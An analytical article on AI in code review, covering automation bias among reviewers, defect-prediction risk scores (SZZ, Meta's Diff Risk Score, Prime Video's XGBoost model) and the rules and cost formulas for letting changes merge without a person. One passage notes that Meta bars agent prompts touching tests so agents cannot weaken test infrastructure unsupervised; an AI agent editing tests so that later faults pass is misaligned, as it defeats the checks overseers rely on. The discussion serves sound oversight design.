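Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's verdict too much and so check less. It matters more as AI review spreads. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, according to the company's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how seeing an AI review first affects human reviewers. They had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, from logic bugs to duplicated code. The developers did a third of the reviews alone, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI review.

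Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also reported a median of 50%, even though GPT-4 had pointed out 42% on average. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and searched the rest of the code as well as the developers who worked alone, they would have reported about 71%. This estimate assumes that developers working alone were as likely to find the problems GPT-4 missed as the ones it found. If GPT-4 and the developers both tended to find the easy problems, the figure would be lower, but still above 50%.

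Starting from GPT-4's review increased the number of minor problems developers reported but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time. This may be because the developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 had raised and mostly commented on the lines it had already marked. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better AI reviewer would leave fewer problems for people to find. When the supplied review was complete, reviewers typically reported everything in it, so deferring to it did no harm. But if people search only the code that the AI flags, their approval adds little protection against the faults it misses.

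Another experiment found no such narrowing. According to Fregnan and colleagues, Spadini and colleagues expected an existing comment about one bug to make reviewers overlook other types of bug. It didn't, and it reminded reviewers to look for a type they usually ignored. The results may differ because a single comment prompts reviewers to keep looking, whereas a full review looks like finished work.

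A low risk score might be worse than either, because it suggests there is nothing to find and doesn't show the reviewer where to look first. Neither experiment tested this. If the effect is real, a team that shows scores to reviewers but still requires them to approve every change could weaken its review of low-scoring changes without saving any time. It could avoid this by showing only high scores, although reviewers would soon learn that a missing score meant low risk.

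Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. A guide from GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, instead recommends running the AI first so that the author can fix obvious problems before a person reviews the change. This saves the reviewer from pointing out trivial mistakes, but it also makes the code tidier, and the guide warns that agent-written changes are already too easy to approve because the code looks clean and the tests pass.

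### What a team loses by dropping empty reviews

Even if most human reviews are a formality, dropping review could still do harm, because the few careful reviews may catch the faults that matter most.

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. Its reviewers read 200 properly and rubber-stamp the other 800, and a proper reading catches 60% of harmful changes. If reviewers choose what to read at random, they will catch about one harmful change. If they choose the 200 that look most dangerous, and those contain 8 of the 10 harmful ones, they will catch about five:

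| | Caught among the 200 riskiest-looking | Caught among the other 800 | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read at random | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Reviewers read what looks risky | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

Both teams rubber-stamp 80% of their changes, so a manager can't judge how useful review is from that figure alone. The second team would lose a great deal by ending review altogether. It could stop requiring approval for the 800 rubber-stamped changes without letting more faults through, but only if its gate selected those same 800. A gate based on risk scores might not, because the deleted function would probably score low, while an engineer who remembers the nightly billing job would stop and read that change.

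The argument that human approval is often a formality therefore gives some support to replacing review for a low-risk subset of changes, but almost none to replacing it for every change. The case for replacing it in that subset again depends on the catch rate among low-scoring changes.

Dropping review could also make engineers less careful. Someone who expects a colleague to read a change has a reason to tidy and test it first, even if the colleague then approves it unread. The experiments on reviewers don't measure this effect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a related 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The engineer who submits an agent's work may be the only person who looks at it, and is more likely to skip that check if nobody will ask about it.

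A team could keep much of this incentive by examining a random sample of changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check for AI laboratories, where independent auditors would pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from an AI. If staff couldn't adequately explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits, and sampling after the merge would discourage carelessness but wouldn't stop faults from being merged.

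### Whether reviewing everything causes inattention

Supporters of gates can reply that compulsory review itself causes rubber-stamping. If a team requires approval for more changes than its members can read, they have to approve some unread or stop shipping. Removing easy changes from the queue should leave more time for the difficult ones.

Bodkin and colleagues' data are consistent with the first part of this argument. Their monthly figures imply that people left about 17,000 line comments on reviewed changes in January 2024 and about 37,000 in June 2026, while the amount of reviewed code grew roughly fivefold. People were clearly still reviewing, but they commented less per line. The later data also cover more repositories, so individual reviewers may not have been doing more. Practitioners quoted in Agarwal and colleagues' study fear that skimming reinforces itself, because reviewers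 who skim for long enough lose the skill to review more closely.

There is less support for the second part of the argument, that reviewers will use the time they save to read other changes more carefully. The experiment with security instructions shows that people find much more when they know what to look for, so a gate that sent them fewer changes, each with a specific reason, could improve review. In Meta's trial, risky changes also drew more comments when they were given extra reviewers, but the trial did not take easier work away. After a gate removes half the queue, a manager may decide the team needs fewer reviewers, or engineers may spend the time starting more agents. In either case, the difficult changes would get no more attention than before.

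## Building a risk score for a code change

Defect prediction is a research field that uses past data to estimate which code contains faults. Early models identified risky files or whole components. A gate needs an estimate for each change before it merges. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction.

To build such a model, a team usually labels its past changes as harmful or harmless, describes each change with a set of numbers called features, fits a model that relates the features to the labels, and tests the model on later changes. Labeling the past changes causes the most trouble.

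### Labelling past changes

Projects rarely record which change introduced a fault, but they usually record the fix. Most researchers therefore work backwards from the fix using SZZ, an algorithm that Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published in 2005. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and the history of one line of its code looks like this:

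| Month | Change | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March | A adds the line, with a mistake | `if total > 50` |
| May | B renames a variable | `if order_total > 50` |
| June | C fixes bug 812 | `if order_total >= 50` |

SZZ searches the descriptions of changes for bug numbers and words such as "fix", and finds change C. It confirms in the bug tracker that 812 is a bug, finds the line that C altered, and looks up which change had last edited that line before C. That was B, so SZZ wrongly labels B harmful and A harmless. If nobody had renamed the variable, SZZ would have correctly picked A.

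The Linux kernel is a good place to measure such errors because, since 2013, its developers have noted in many fixes which earlier change caused the fault. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested the original algorithm and five variants on 76,046 pairs of fixes and the changes that made them necessary. Precision and recall were between 0.40 and 0.60 for all six, so roughly half of the changes they flagged were not the cause, and they missed roughly half of the real causes.

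Some of these misses are unavoidable for any method that traces edited lines. About 17% of the Linux fixes only added lines, so there was no old line to trace. In other cases, the cause was in a different file from the fix. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two groups together make up nearly a quarter of the total.

SZZ also misses faults caused by deleting code. It can trace a fault only to a change that wrote or edited a line, so it labels every change that only deletes code as harmless, including the one that broke the billing job by deleting a function. A model trained on these labels would learn that such changes are always safe. Only 0.7% of the fault-causing changes in the Linux data added no lines, so the error hardly affects the averages there, but it could matter a lot to a company whose agents remove unused code every day.

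Bug trackers add more errors. In five open-source projects, *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013) found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature or a documentation update. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) call inaccurate labels a severe threat to the validity of defect prediction research. Wrong labels affect testing as well as training. In the example, a model that flagged change A would be marked as raising a false alarm, and one that passed change B would be marked as missing a fault. A paper's reported recall therefore partly measures how well its model reproduces SZZ's mistakes.

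Language models can now trace a bug to the commit that introduced it much more accurately than earlier methods. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave an agent each fix and the history of the files it touched. The agent turned the fix into short search terms and searched the earlier changes for them. On Linux fixes, this raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.64 for the best previous method to 0.81. The original 2005 algorithm scored 0.54, so the agent improved the score by 0.17, compared with 0.10 from the previous twenty years of refinements.

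A company that investigates its incidents can avoid SZZ. At Meta, according to Abreu and colleagues, experts identify the change behind each incident by hand. These labels are much more reliable than SZZ's, but few changes are labeled harmful: 1,981 of the 855,282 used to train Meta's models. Changes with faults too small to cause an incident are also labeled harmless.

### Asking developers for the label

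A team could also ask developers to rate the risk of their own changes. Shihab, Hassan and colleagues (2012) tried this for a year at Research In Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones, in *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes*. More than 450 developers marked over 7,000 of their changes as either risky, meaning that the change needed extra review or testing, or not risky.

All the developers had the same definition of a risky change, but they applied it differently. Teams working on application code tended to call a change risky only if it was large, while the user interface team called a change risky if it might affect other parts of the program. A model using 23 features of the change explained 4.4% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the developer's name raised this to 32.6%. When Shihab and colleagues built separate models for the ten developers with the most changes,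 average recall was about 67%, and precision was 87% better than flagging changes at random.

Of the changes that developers marked as not risky, 3.1% introduced a bug. The company kept its base rate confidential, so it is hard to judge how good that is. Among the "not risky" changes that introduced a bug, 70.8% depended on or required other recent changes, compared with 7.4% of those that didn't introduce one. These figures imply that a "not risky" change had about a 23% chance of introducing a bug if it had such related changes, and about a 1% chance if it didn't. A reviewer who read only those with related changes would have read about 9% of the "not risky" changes and seen 71% of the ones that introduced a bug.

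### Choosing features

In 2000 Audris Mockus and David Weiss modelled the risk of changes to 5ESS, a telephone switching system with tens of millions of lines of code. They found that risk rose with the number of subsystems a change touched and fell with the programmer's experience. Their model scored groups of related changes and covered a single product. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, a team that included Mockus, extended the approach to individual changes, using more than 250,000 of them from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 features in five groups:

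| Group | Examples | Why it might affect risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Number of files and subsystems edited; how evenly the edits are spread | The author has more places to keep track of |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files beforehand | There is more to get wrong |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a fault | Code that had one fault often has others |
| History | Number of developers who have edited the files; time since the last edit | Files that many people edit tend to have more faults |
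| Experience | The author's earlier changes, overall and in the same subsystem | Authors who know the system make fewer mistakes |

Kamei and colleagues use entropy to measure how widely a change is spread across files. If a change edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, the files' shares of the edited lines are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Multiplying each share by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign gives 1.46. The maximum for three files is 1.58, when each has an equal share, so this change is spread fairly widely.

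Software can calculate all 14 features from a project's history with little computation, whatever programming language the project uses. But none of the features depends on what the code does. Abreu and colleagues point out that an edit to a comment can't cause an incident, yet a model of this kind may flag the edit because the same file caused an incident before. The experience features are also hard to interpret when the author is an agent.

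### Scoring a change by hand

Kamei and colleagues used logistic regression, which is still a common starting point. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

To fit the model, a computer finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes of past changes as likely as possible. The weights below are invented, but the features resemble those in Meta's first model. The example change edits four files, at least one of which has caused an incident before and belongs to a critical service. Its author has made 20 earlier changes.

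| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −6.50 |
| Logarithm of the number of files | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.8 | +1.11 |
| Earlier incident in a file | 1 (yes) | 1.2 | +1.20 |
| Critical service | 1 (yes) | 0.9 | +0.90 |
| Logarithm of the author's earlier changes, plus one | ln 21 = 3.04 | −0.2 | −0.61 |
| Total (*z*) | | | −3.90 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^3.90), or about 2%. The model is easy to explain because each weight has a fixed effect on the odds. For example, an earlier incident in the file multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

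Suppose the same author deletes the unused function, which is in a single file with no earlier incidents and no link to a critical service. The total falls to −7.11 and the risk to 0.08%. Nothing in the model represents the nightly billing job, so no choice of weights could make the score reflect the danger.

Across the 11 projects, Kamei and colleagues' models had an average recall of 64% and a precision of 34%. In the open-source projects, about 20% of changes introduced a defect, and the models did slightly better. On an average day, with 9.4 changes, they would flag 3.4, of which 1.3 would introduce a defect. Those flags are useful for directing reviewers' attention. But about 0.6 of the other 6.0 changes would also introduce a defect, so a gate that merged those changes unread would let through a defect in about one out of ten. Most of those defects would be much less serious than an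 incident at Meta.

The time it takes to read a change also affects how useful a score is. Kamei and colleagues assumed that reviewers could read only 20% of all modified lines. Reviewers who picked changes at random would find 20% of the harmful ones. Those who started with the highest scores would find only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, because the riskiest changes were often huge and quickly used up the limit. Predicting risk per modified line instead raised the average to 35%. Size also matters for a gate that merges the low-scoring half of changes unread. If those changes are mostly small edits, the gate removes far less than half of the reading.

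### More complex models and fairer tests

From 2019, researchers tried to replace hand-picked features with deep learning models that read the change itself. DeepJIT applied a neural network to the edited code and the description of the change. *CC2Vec* (2020) added a representation of which lines the author had deleted and inserted, which raised DeepJIT's AUC from 76.8 to 82.2 on Qt and from 75.1 to 80.9 on OpenStack, a cloud computing project. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model gives a random harmful change a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50.

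Later work cast doubt on the gains. *JITLine* (2021) pointed out that CC2Vec's training data included the test changes, though not their labels. A live system can't train on the changes it will score, because they don't exist yet. Without the test changes in training, CC2Vec's F1 score fell by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) went further and proposed LAPredict, a logistic regression with one feature, the number of lines added.

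LAPredict, which relies on a count of added lines, held up well in a comparison by other researchers. *CCRep* (2023) introduced a newer model, pretrained on large amounts of code, that beat LAPredict by an average of 5.6%, DeepJIT by 7.3% and CC2Vec by 7.4%. LAPredict therefore did slightly better than DeepJIT and CC2Vec, the two older deep learning models. A pretrained model can improve on a line count, but in this case only modestly.

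The way researchers divide their data can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Many use cross-validation, in which they split the changes at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested every part. The model may then be trained on an incident from June before it predicts the risk of a change made in March. Kamei and colleagues used cross-validation, while Meta tested its models on later changes. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) cites work by McIntosh and Kamei that recommends testing in time order. *KG-Commit* (2026) reports that the same two researchers found that the properties of fault-causing changes shift as a project develops. A score will therefore probably become less accurate after deployment unless the team regularly retrains the model.

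### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Before Meta had a statistical model, experts listed which parts of the codebase to lock during a freeze. The locks blocked harmless edits, and the list needed constant updating. Abreu and colleagues describe how engineers replaced this list with a logistic regression. They calculated nearly 100 candidate features, grouped correlated ones, and kept about a dozen, preferring those that were easy to explain and that the change's author could act on. These cover the size and spread of the change, the complexity and incident history of the files, and the author's experience.

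The team then tested whether language models could do better. They trained every model on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested it on changes from July to early October 2023, including the 305 that had caused an incident. The last column below shows how many of the 305 each model would have missed if Meta had stopped only the higher-scoring half of changes.

| Model | Caught in riskiest 5% | Caught in riskiest 10% | Caught in riskiest 50% | Missed in safer half |
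|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% | 47 |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% | 95 |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% | 52 |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% | 35 |

StarBERT, an older type of language model that Meta trained on its own changes, tasks and incident reports, caught only 0.61, 0.85 and 0.81 times as many incidents as the logistic regression at the three levels. The best results came from iDiffLlama, a version of Meta's Llama model trained on past changes as well as ordinary code. It caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression, and outperformed a related model more than twice its size that had not been trained on changes.

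iDiffLlama takes the title of a change, the author's test plan and the edited code as input. To fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), the team put each past change between special markers, followed by "1" if it had caused an incident and "0" if it hadn't. The model learned to produce the final digit.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or single character) before it writes one. Meta's system uses the probability of "1" as the risk score, rather than the digit the model writes. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.08 and "0" a probability of 0.92, the score is 0.08. Another change might score 0.01. The model would answer "0" for both changes, but the scores show which one it rates as riskier, and a percentile-based gate needs that ranking.

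The score is not the actual probability of an incident. Because harmful changes are rare, the team trained the model on a mixture with five harmless changes for every harmful one, while the test data had about 593. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated to the training mixture, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of only about 0.8%, because the true odds are 5/593 of the odds in the mixture. Correcting for this difference would not affect how the changes are ranked.

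Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. When the team instead trained a small separate classifier on iDiffLlama's internal representation of each change, the 5% of changes scored riskiest contained 12.1% of incidents, fewer than with the regression. The fine-tuned model also worked in another Meta organisation whose changes it had not been trained on. The 5% of changes it scored riskiest there contained 21.9% of 160 incidents, compared with 11.9% for that organisation's own regression.

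The language model's advantage over the regression is largest among the riskiest changes, where it helps reviewers decide what to look at. A gate that merged the safer half would benefit less. It would let through 35 incidents with the language model instead of 47 with the regression, but the language model needs specialised processors to run. The two approaches have different strengths, and Abreu and colleagues describe adding the language model's score to the regression as a feature.

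By 2025 Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run. During one major event in 2024, Meta used the score to land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, and the company reported minimal production impact. Passing a freeze is different from skipping review, so this is weak evidence about whether the score can replace a reviewer.

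### Prime Video's model

Meta's regression relies on years of history about files and authors. Kurup and colleagues left such information out of Prime Video's model because services there come and go so quickly that their history becomes outdated, new projects have no history, and recording each engineer's mistakes raises privacy concerns. The model instead uses 28 features of the change and the code it edits, which cover the code's structure and complexity, the number of lines added and deleted, violations of style rules, and the type of change, such as a correction or an adaptation.

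Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracts most of the numbers, largely by counting, so engineers don't have to maintain a separate measuring script for each programming language. On 60 samples, its measurements correlated at 0.73 with those from scripts. Kurup and colleagues then pass the numbers to XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

They report an average recall of 0.83 and F1 score of 0.81 across two datasets, Prime Video's own changes and 22,300 changes from 14 open-source Apache projects. On Prime Video's changes, recall was 0.788 and F1 was 0.846. The amount of code changed was a poor predictor of risk. With only those features, F1 was 0.565, and removing them from the full model made no real difference. With only the features describing structure and complexity, F1 was 0.809. These results are hard to reconcile with LAPredict,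 which used only the number of added lines.

Some of the Prime Video results look too good. A logistic regression with the same features had an F1 score of only 0.145, so the gap between the simple and complex models was far wider than at Meta. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation and left training on earlier changes and testing on later ones to future work. Many of their structural features describe whole files, so two changes to the same file will have similar values, and a flexible model could learn to recognise files that had harmful changes in the training data. The 149 harmful changes also appear to come from only 100 code reviews, so related changes may have ended up in both training and test data. These problems don't prove that the figures are inflated, but they are reasons not to expect the same performance on future changes.

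Kurup and colleagues want the model to flag changes for engineers, not to decide alone. Before relying on it, they plan to run it in shadow mode during live events, recording its decisions without acting on them. They prefer recall to precision, but they set the threshold to maximise F1, which gives the two equal weight. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had a recall of 0.830. Per 1,000 changes, it would have caught about two more harmful ones than XGBoost and raised about seven more false alarms. By their own reasoning, the extra catches justify the extra false alarms. They would be even more valuable if a gate merged every unflagged change, because no engineer would have a chance to catch the harmful changes the model missed.

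### Asking a language model for a verdict

A team can ask a general-purpose language model whether a change is risky and why, instead of training its own model. This requires no labelled history, so a new project can do it on its first day. The model can also assess what the code does, and might flag a change that removes a check on user input, which counts of lines or files would not reveal.

Abreu and colleagues considered this method and rejected it. They needed a score for ranking changes, and the numbers a model writes on request may not be comparable between changes. They also found that a single change often filled much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), leaving little room for examples. Current models have much larger windows, so the second objection is weaker than it was in 2024.

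In a test at Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues gave Claude the change, its description, the extracted features and some business context. With six labelled examples, F1 rose from 0.216 with Sonnet 3.7 to 0.261 with Sonnet 4.5, but many false alarms kept it far below XGBoost's 0.846.

Low precision matters less for a gate than for a warning system. Out of 1,000 changes, a prompted Sonnet 4.5 would pass about 752, of which about 11 (1.5%) would be harmful, compared with 1.1% for XGBoost. If people currently review all 1,000 changes, even Sonnet 4.5 would spare them about three quarters of those reviews, at a somewhat higher risk per change.

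The model's reasons may be more useful than its label. If it writes that a nightly job calls the deleted function by name, an engineer can check that in a minute, but they can't check a score of 0.08 the same way. The model can also give a convincing but false reason. Abreu and colleagues cited this as one reason for not training their model to explain itself, although Meta has since said it wants to add plain-language explanations. To find the billing job, the model would also need to search the rest of the codebase, and Kurup and colleagues didn't give Claude that ability.

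### Whether engineers act on predictions

An accurate prediction helps a reviewer only if it changes what the reviewer does. Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a bug prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

This counts against the claim that a score can direct reviewers' attention, at least if the team only displays it. Meta's later experiment with risky changes had more success, but it also assigned an extra reviewer and made authors respond to the warning. That added pressure, rather than a better prediction, may explain the difference.

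The Google result is less of a problem for a gate, which acts on the score whether or not anyone pays attention to it. One of the paper's authors made a similar point in a retrospective quoted on a programming blog (Boyter, 2015). Developers had judged the underlying algorithm fairly good at finding bad code, and the author thought its most promising uses were automated, such as running the tests most likely to fail first. A wrong prediction there only delays a test result. Merging a change without review is also automated, but a wrong prediction in that case puts a fault into production.

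## Deciding which changes may merge without a person

A team that sets up a gate must list the changes that always need a person and choose the risk-score threshold below which the rest can merge without one. The list consists of eligibility rules, which rely on facts that software can check directly, such as who wrote a change and which files it edits. The threshold relies on an estimate, which is least reliable for rare kinds of failure because the training data contain few or no examples of them.

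### Eligibility rules

Adams and colleagues describe the eligibility rules for Meta's RADAR in unusual detail. A change written by a person is ineligible if it touches open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls or any file on a blocklist, or if a reviewer has already rejected it. The author must belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures, and an intern must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. These rules exclude code where a fault would be unusually harmful or where some other policy requires a person, without estimating whether the change contains a fault. They probably also make it more likely that the author can repair a bad merge quickly.

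For changes written by RACER, Meta's coding agent, eligibility to merge without a person depends on the track record of the prewritten prompt that produced them. Over the previous 60 days, the prompt's changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. Each prompt also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if a prompt with a good record starts producing bad changes.

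Eligibility rules can also permit automatic merging. A codemod is a program that makes the same mechanical edit in many files, such as replacing calls to an old function with calls to a new one. If the codemod doesn't use a language model, Meta's engineers can approve the program once instead of reviewing thousands of edits, and its changes then merge without a risk score or an AI review. When a language model writes the edits, each one may come out differently, so Meta checks them individually.

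Companies disagree about whether changes to tests should merge without a person. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs*, the documentation for a commercial AI reviewer, recommends test-only changes as good candidates. Meta excludes any RACER prompt with "test" in its name, so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised. A test change can't bring down the live service directly, but if it weakens a test, it can let later faults through, and an incident investigation may never trace them back to that change. A team could reasonably let agents add tests without human review but require a person to review any edit to an existing test.

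Rules based on file paths have a more general weakness, because an edit can affect code outside its own directory. A team can require human review of every change in the billing directory and still merge the deletion from the earlier example without review, because the deleted function might be in a shared library that the nightly billing job uses.

The rules also affect which harmful changes the score needs to catch. If half of the harmful changes that a score catches are in billing code, and a rule already sends all billing code to a person, the score adds only half as much protection as a reader would expect from its recall. A team should therefore evaluate its score only on changes that are eligible to merge without a person.

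### Finding the riskiest changes and certifying the safest

According to Adams and colleagues, Meta optimises its Diff Risk Score to catch as many incident-causing changes as possible while flagging a fixed share of changes. In their example, a score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Suppose a company has 100,000 proposed changes, and 200 of them would cause an incident if they merged as submitted. A score with that performance would flag 10,000 changes, 120 of them harmful. Its precision is only 1.2%, but that is six times the base rate of 0.2%, so the flags would help reviewers decide where to spend extra time. The other 80 harmful changes would be among the 90,000 that the score didn't flag.

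A gate that merges the safest half needs to know how many of those 80 are in the lowest-scoring 50,000, and recall at the top doesn't answer that. All three of the scores below catch 120 harmful changes in the riskiest 10%:

| How the score ranks the other 90% | Harmful in riskiest 10% | Harmful in next 40% | Harmful in safest 50% | Harm rate in safest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 120 | 75 | 5 | 0.01% |
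| Moderately well | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0.04% |
| No better than chance | 120 | 36 | 44 | 0.09% |

The three are equally good at directing attention to the top 10%, but if they were used to decide which changes merge without a person, the worst would merge almost nine times as many harmful changes as the best.

Meta's published tests show a mild case of this. The fine-tuned iCodeLlama model caught clearly more incidents than the logistic regression in the riskiest 10% of changes, but it missed five more in the safer half. Those five could easily be chance, but iCodeLlama's lead had disappeared by the middle of the ranking.

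A stricter threshold also does little to stop a change like the deleted function, because its risk score is among the lowest. Allowing only the lowest-scoring 5% of changes to merge without review, instead of the lowest 50%, would send many harmless edits to reviewers and might still let this one through.

RADAR's AI reviewer comes closer than a risk score to certifying a change as safe. Adams and colleagues explain that, to approve a change, it must place every edit in a known safe category, such as formatting, logging or documentation, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security problem sends the change to a person. Approval therefore requires a positive reason, whereas a low risk score may only mean that the model detected no signs of risk. But removing unused code is also one of the safe categories, so the deleted function would pass unless the reviewer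 detected that the billing job still used it.

Showing that a group of changes is safe also takes much more data than showing that another group is risky. If a test finds 120 harmful changes among the riskiest 10%, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 100 to 143. If it finds 5 in the safest half, the interval runs from about 2 to 12, so the true harm rate could be more than double the observed one.

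When a test finds no harmful changes, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit of the 95% interval for the harmful rate at about 3 divided by the number of changes. A RACER prompt with 500 merged changes and no incidents could therefore still have an incident rate as high as 0.6%. That is more than three times the 0.17% that Meta recorded across all changes in one organisation in 2023, so 500 changes without an incident rule out only quite dangerous prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% would take about 7,500 changes without an incident.

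### When skipping review saves money

A harm rate is low enough when reviewing the changes would cost more than the failures that review would prevent. Skipping review pays if

*h* × *c* × *L* < *r*

where *h* is the share of changes in the group that would cause harm without review, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the average cost of a failure and *r* is the cost of one review. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. The catch rate belongs there because failures that reviewers would have missed anyway are not a cost of skipping review.

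Suppose a review takes an engineer 20 minutes at $90 an hour, or $30, and the average failure costs $100,000. With the score that ranks moderately well, 0.04% of changes in the safest half are harmful. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes, each review prevents an average loss of 0.0004 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $20, so skipping review saves a net $10 per change. Across all 50,000 changes in that half, the company would save $1.5 million in review time and have 10 more failures, costing $1 million.

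The answer depends heavily on the catch rate and on how well the score ranks the safer changes. This table gives the average loss that one review would prevent:

| Harmful changes in the safest 50,000 | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2 | $5 | $9 |
| 20 | $8 | $20 | $36 |
| 44 | $18 | $44 | $79 |

Review costs $30, and it prevents more than $30 of harm in only three of the cases. With 20 harmful changes, reviewing and skipping review break even at a catch rate of 75%. With 5, skipping review is cheaper even if reviewers catch every harmful change. Few companies know their catch rate or how many harmful changes are in their safest half, so most can't tell which cell of the table applies to them. They can still work out how much harm it would take to change the decision.

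An average for the whole group can also hide a bad threshold. Suppose 2 of the 20 harmful changes are in the safest quarter of all changes and 18 are in the second-safest. If review catches half of them, it prevents an average loss of $4 per change in the safest quarter and $36 in the second. The safest half passes the test as a group, but the company would do better to merge only the safest quarter without review and keep reviewing the second. A team that raises its threshold from P25 to P50, as Meta did, needs to know the harm rate among the newly admitted changes as well as the new average.

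#### One rare, very expensive failure

Now suppose that, besides the 20 ordinary harmful changes, one change in the safest 50,000 would leak customer data at a cost of $5 million. That adds $100 of expected loss per change. If reviewers catch half of such leaks, each review now prevents an expected loss of $20 + $50 = $70, so the possibility of this one leak makes all 50,000 changes worth reviewing.

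An expensive failure justifies review only if reviewers are likely to catch it. In one experiment with planted faults, only 1 of 33 reviewers who were given no hint noticed sensitive data in an error message. At that catch rate, the possible leak adds $3 to the value of each review, for a total of $23, and skipping review still looks cheaper. At the 46% catch rate of reviewers who had been told to look for security problems, the total would be $66, provided they still caught half of the ordinary faults.

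A company may also not know that it faces such a loss. If a leak happens once in 50,000 changes on average, there is a 37% chance that a given 50,000 changes will include none. The company's records would then show an average failure cost of $100,000, and by the formula it should merge. Even with accurate figures, expected cost is a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt the company.

Eligibility rules deal with this problem better than a lower threshold would. The team can send every change that handles customer data to a person with security instructions and use the formula for the rest, where the costs are more predictable. The rule will miss some dangerous code, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened.

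#### What to count as the cost of a review

Besides taking 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, a review delays the change while it waits for a reviewer, and that delay can matter more. But review also makes code easier to maintain and spreads knowledge of the system. A team should subtract the value of those benefits from *r*, even if it can only guess at that value. If the benefits are worth $12 per review, the effective cost falls from $30 to $18, and the company in the first calculation should keep reviewing.

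Automated review also has a small cost. Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, reports that the company behind the to-do app Todoist runs about 4,500 AI reviews a month at an average cost below $2 each. Todoist uses them to complement human reviewers, but a company that used them as a replacement would save about $28 per change in this example instead of $30.

If an AI review runs first, *h* should cover only the harmful changes it misses, and *c* should be the share of those that a person would catch. If people and the AI tend to find the same faults, that share could be far below the person's usual catch rate, which would strengthen the case for skipping human review.

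### Calibration

To use the formula on individual changes, a team needs the score to be a probability. A score is calibrated if predicted rates of harm match observed ones, so about 1% of changes scored at 1% turn out to be harmful. A score can rank changes perfectly without being calibrated. Halving every calibrated score, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. Adams and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean adjusting the threshold.

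A team can check calibration by grouping past changes with similar scores and counting the harmful ones. If 20,000 changes have scores close to 0.5%, about 100 should be harmful. If only 40 are, scores in that range are two and a half times too high, and the team can convert 0.5% to 0.2%. Repeating this for other ranges produces a conversion curve. As long as the curve always rises, it corrects the probabilities without reordering the changes.

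If the scores are calibrated, a change should merge without review when its probability of harm is below *r* / (*c* × *L*), where *r* is the cost of a review, *c* is the probability that the review catches the problem, and *L* is the cost of a failure. With a $30 review, a 50% catch rate and a $100,000 failure, the threshold is 0.06%.

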